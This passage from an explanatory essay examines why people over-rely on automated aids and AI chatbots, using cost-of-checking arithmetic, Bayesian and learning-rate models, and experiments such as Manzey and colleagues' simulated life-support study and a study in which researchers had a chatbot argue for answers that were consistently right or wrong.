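The gaps between people can shrink without weakening the correlation, because a correlation depends on people's relative positions. If everyone saw the same recommendations and held their first opinions equally firmly, the person who began as the most trusting would remain so. The correlation weakens only if other differences, such as chance differences in the errors people see, outweigh what remains of the disposition. Suppose people's starting estimates of the aid's reliability have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each counts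 as much as 10 past recommendations. If everyone encounters the aid's errors at random, the starting estimates will explain 36% of the variance in people's estimates after 20 recommendations and 10% after 100.

### When checking is worth the cost

A difference in belief matters for over-reliance only if it changes what people do. A simple rule is to check a recommendation when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of checking

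Suppose a missed error means a loss of 10 units, and a check always reveals an error if there is one. At first, the optimist expects to lose 0.10 × 10 = 1 unit by not checking, and the sceptic expects to lose 5. If checking itself means a loss of between 1 and 5 units, the sceptic checks and the optimist doesn't. After 20 recommendations, their expected losses from not checking are 1.0 and about 1.7, so they behave differently only if the loss from checking is between 1.0 and about 1.7. If it is 0.5, both check everything, and if it is 3, neither checks anything.

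The example suggests that traits should matter most when people first use an aid, when they get no feedback on its accuracy, and when the burden of checking is close to the expected harm from an error. If errors are disastrous and checking is easy, everyone should check. This is a strong situation, meaning one that leaves little room for traits to affect behaviour.

People do seem to check less when checking takes longer. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could verify by opening readings from the system. They did nearly all the necessary checks for simple faults. For the most complex faults, verification also required time-consuming interventions in the system, and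 students skipped more of the necessary steps, particularly if their aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis.

### When little checking is the right amount

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that to do so is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously, so even one who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher must first work out how often an ideal operator would check, then show that the real operator checked less.

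Suppose an aid is right 99% of the time, and a person loses 10 units for each error they accept and 0.5 for each check they make. Checking 1,000 recommendations would lose them 500 units, while accepting them all would let through about 10 errors and lose them about 100. The best policy is never to check, and a person who follows it will have an overreliance rate of 100%. If everyone follows it, everyone will have the same rate, so there will be no differences for traits to explain.

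The consequences that matter to a participant may also differ from those the researcher has in mind. Manzey and colleagues paid their students €70 for completing the study. A wrong diagnosis would endanger a crew in the simulated capsule, but it may have caused the student only some embarrassment. Someone who accepts advice carelessly in the laboratory could be weighing the consequences correctly, and might check the same advice at work.

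However, people don't always monitor accurate automation efficiently. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model of how people should divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated. In this model, the best strategy is the same whatever the aid's accuracy, which conflicts with the simple rule above that a more accurate aid deserves fewer checks. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly accurate automation monitored less efficiently. Whether a person counts as complacent therefore depends on which losses the researcher includes when measuring efficiency.

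### What a first failure teaches

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested how experience changes trust and checking. The aid gave 88 students either five or 20 correct diagnoses, then a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Nine of the 44 students without that early experience (20%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had it (5%).

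One early failure explained about 6% of the variance in who made the commission error (the chi-squared statistic of 5.10 divided by 88 people), which is more than most traits explain. But this estimate is based on only 11 errors. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of 0.049.

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more careless. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The difference isn't significant, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if success gradually made people complacent.

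Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. This may look like an overreaction, but a Bayesian learner can behave in the same way. To make up for one error, the number of right recommendations needed is

estimated accuracy ÷ (1 − estimated accuracy)

After one error, someone who thought the aid was 90% accurate would need to see nine correct results for its record to match that belief, and someone who thought it was 95% accurate would need to see 19. The more accurate people expect an aid to be, the longer its first error will affect their trust.

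Among students in the groups that worked with the aid for longest, those who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. This difference lasted even as trust recovered, whereas the updating model predicts that people check less as their confidence returns. The failure may have taught the students a habit of checking, much as Swaroop and colleagues suspected that early practice had taught their participants to verify advice.

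Checking did not always prevent errors. Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to detect it. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had just looked at, so they had apparently not paid attention. People can learn to perform checks without getting better at catching errors.

Manzey and colleagues also concluded that some people are more prone to automation bias than others, because most of the students who had never seen a failure still rejected the wrong diagnosis. But each student faced only one critical wrong diagnosis, at the end, so even equally prone students could have responded differently. If all 44 had had the same 20% chance of accepting it, about nine would have accepted it and the rest would have rejected it.

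Trainers can also let people see an aid fail before they start working with it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with a similar simulation. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants in that study accepted a wrong diagnosis, and people who had not experienced failures in training were more inclined to rely on the aid without properly checking it.

People who see an aid fail may become more careful only with the function that failed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some saw it miss faults during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had seen the misses watched more carefully for faults that set off no alarm and made fewer omission errors, but they did not verify the diagnoses more or make fewer commission errors.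 They seem to have learned separately about the alarms and the diagnoses. If so, someone's record with one function of an aid may be a poor predictor of how they will treat another, even within the same program.

### Advisers that are always wrong

Those experiments used aids that were nearly always right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore an adviser that is always wrong. University students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. Two experiments, one with feedback and one without, also included a condition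 in which it argued for each answer half the time. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student.

The table shows how often students ended up with the chatbot's answer in the final round. Only some students received the correct answer after each round. In the rows for confident students, the final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so accepting the chatbot's answer was always a commission error. In the last two rows, students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

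| Final round | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident students, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident students, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Confident students, hint only, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Confident students, hint only, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people learned within four rounds. Without it, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. (The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.)

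The students without feedback had noticed some of the errors. When the chatbot disagreed with them in the early conversations of the experiment with confident students, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right, but only 48% if it was wrong. Yet noticing some errors did not make them more sceptical in the final round. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

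Even with feedback, unsure students followed the always-wrong chatbot 61% of the time. An optimist who starts at Beta(9, 1) and sees four errors in a row still estimates the chatbot's accuracy at 9 ÷ 14, or 0.64. The students' average confidence in their own answer implied about a 60% chance of being right, so the optimist would still have slight reason to prefer the chatbot's answer. The sceptic's estimate would have fallen to 0.25. Four rounds are too few to erase a strong starting belief, so dispositions could matter in this situation.

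The same reasoning does not explain the confident students, who rated their confidence at 95% on average. Two thirds of them still dropped a correct answer in favour of a chatbot's after it had been right four times. Their stated confidence may have been a poor guide to whether they were right, though. Across the experiments, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

In another experiment, in which all participants received feedback, people learned more from a chatbot's track record than from a human adviser's. They accepted the chatbot's final answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier rounds and 55% of the time if it had been right in two. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. The human advisers may have explained even correct answers badly and so gained little credit for them.

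### Whether dispositions fade

These results show that experience can change reliance, but not that dispositions lose their influence. *Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task* tested more directly whether they do. Participants rated their trust in an automated system before and after using it to search for a target. Their trust fell over the session, and people with a higher propensity to trust machines trusted the system more on average. But the relationship between propensity and trust was much the same before and after the task. This is evidence against the learning account, although it comes from one session and concerns trust, not reliance.

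Hass's results fit the account better, because participants got feedback after every image and none of the traits predicted how often they used the system. If the account is right, some of those traits might have predicted use on the first few images but not on later ones, which an average over the whole session would hide.

People may also differ less at first contact than the example of the optimist and the sceptic suggests. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who disagreed with the chatbot in the first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time. Trust seemed to start high and fall when people saw evidence of errors, rather than build up gradually. If nearly everyone starts as an optimist, there will be few differences in behaviour for traits to explain on the first day either.

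In the first three experiments, Jones and colleagues also measured need for cognition. Students one standard deviation higher on this trait were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt the adviser's answer. This corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.10 with a single decision, or less than 1% of the variance. For confident students who talked to the chatbot and received feedback, the chatbot's track record explained about 21% of the variance in the final decision. This comparison favours the track record because the researchers contrasted a perfect adviser with a useless one. The learning account predicts that need for cognition matters more without feedback, but they did not report whether it did.

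To test the prediction about effort, a study would need to vary how much effort a check takes and measure the same trait in each condition. The correlation between the trait and over-reliance should be highest when checking takes moderate effort and close to zero when it takes very little or a great deal.

### People who learn at different rates

Even if everyone's first opinion fades, people may differ in how they learn, and a stable difference in learning would itself be a trait. One common model updates an estimate by a fixed fraction of each surprise:

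new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose two people both start with an estimate of 0.80, but one has a learning rate of 0.05 and the other 0.30. After one error, their estimates fall to 0.76 and 0.56. If the aid is then right five times in a row, they rise to 0.81 and 0.93. The fast learner therefore trusts the aid less than the slow learner just after the error, but more after the five right recommendations. Even a researcher who measured learning rates perfectly would find that they correlated negatively with trust at the first point and positively at the second.

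There is some evidence of such differences. For example, all-or-none thinkers lost trust more sharply than other people after a system made errors. But it isn't clear that people's learning rates are stable, since one of the rates Karvelis and colleagues measured had low retest reliability.

People also learn from more than an aid's record. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did a memory task with an automated aid and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. They showed an outcome bias, judging the aid partly by how the trial turned out, so the aid's errors lowered their trust more when their own final answer was also wrong. They also showed a contrast effect, judging the aid against their own performance. Someone who is good at the task catches more of the aid's errors and needs its help less often, so skilled and unskilled people could learn different things from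 the same 40 recommendations. Skill would then affect reliance through learning, even if it were unrelated to a person's general attitude to machines.

### When people learn only by checking

In the example of the optimist and the sceptic, both always find out whether the aid was right. At work, people may find out only if they check, so a starting disposition can persist by affecting whether they check.

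Suppose a check costs $2 and an error costs $10, so checking is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 20%. A sceptic who expects errors half of the time starts by checking everything. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the sceptic's estimated chance of error falls below 20% after about a dozen recommendations, and the sceptic stops checking. The sceptic then behaves like an optimist who expected few errors and never checked.

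If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the sceptic is right to keep checking. The optimist expects an error rate of 10% and doesn't check, so never discovers that the true rate is 40%. The optimist loses an average of 4 units on each unchecked recommendation, twice the loss from checking. The difference in disposition therefore persists only with the bad aid, where over-reliance does more harm.

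A few compulsory checks could break this pattern. With the 60% accurate aid, about six would typically raise the optimist's estimated chance of error above 20%, and from then on the optimist would choose to check.
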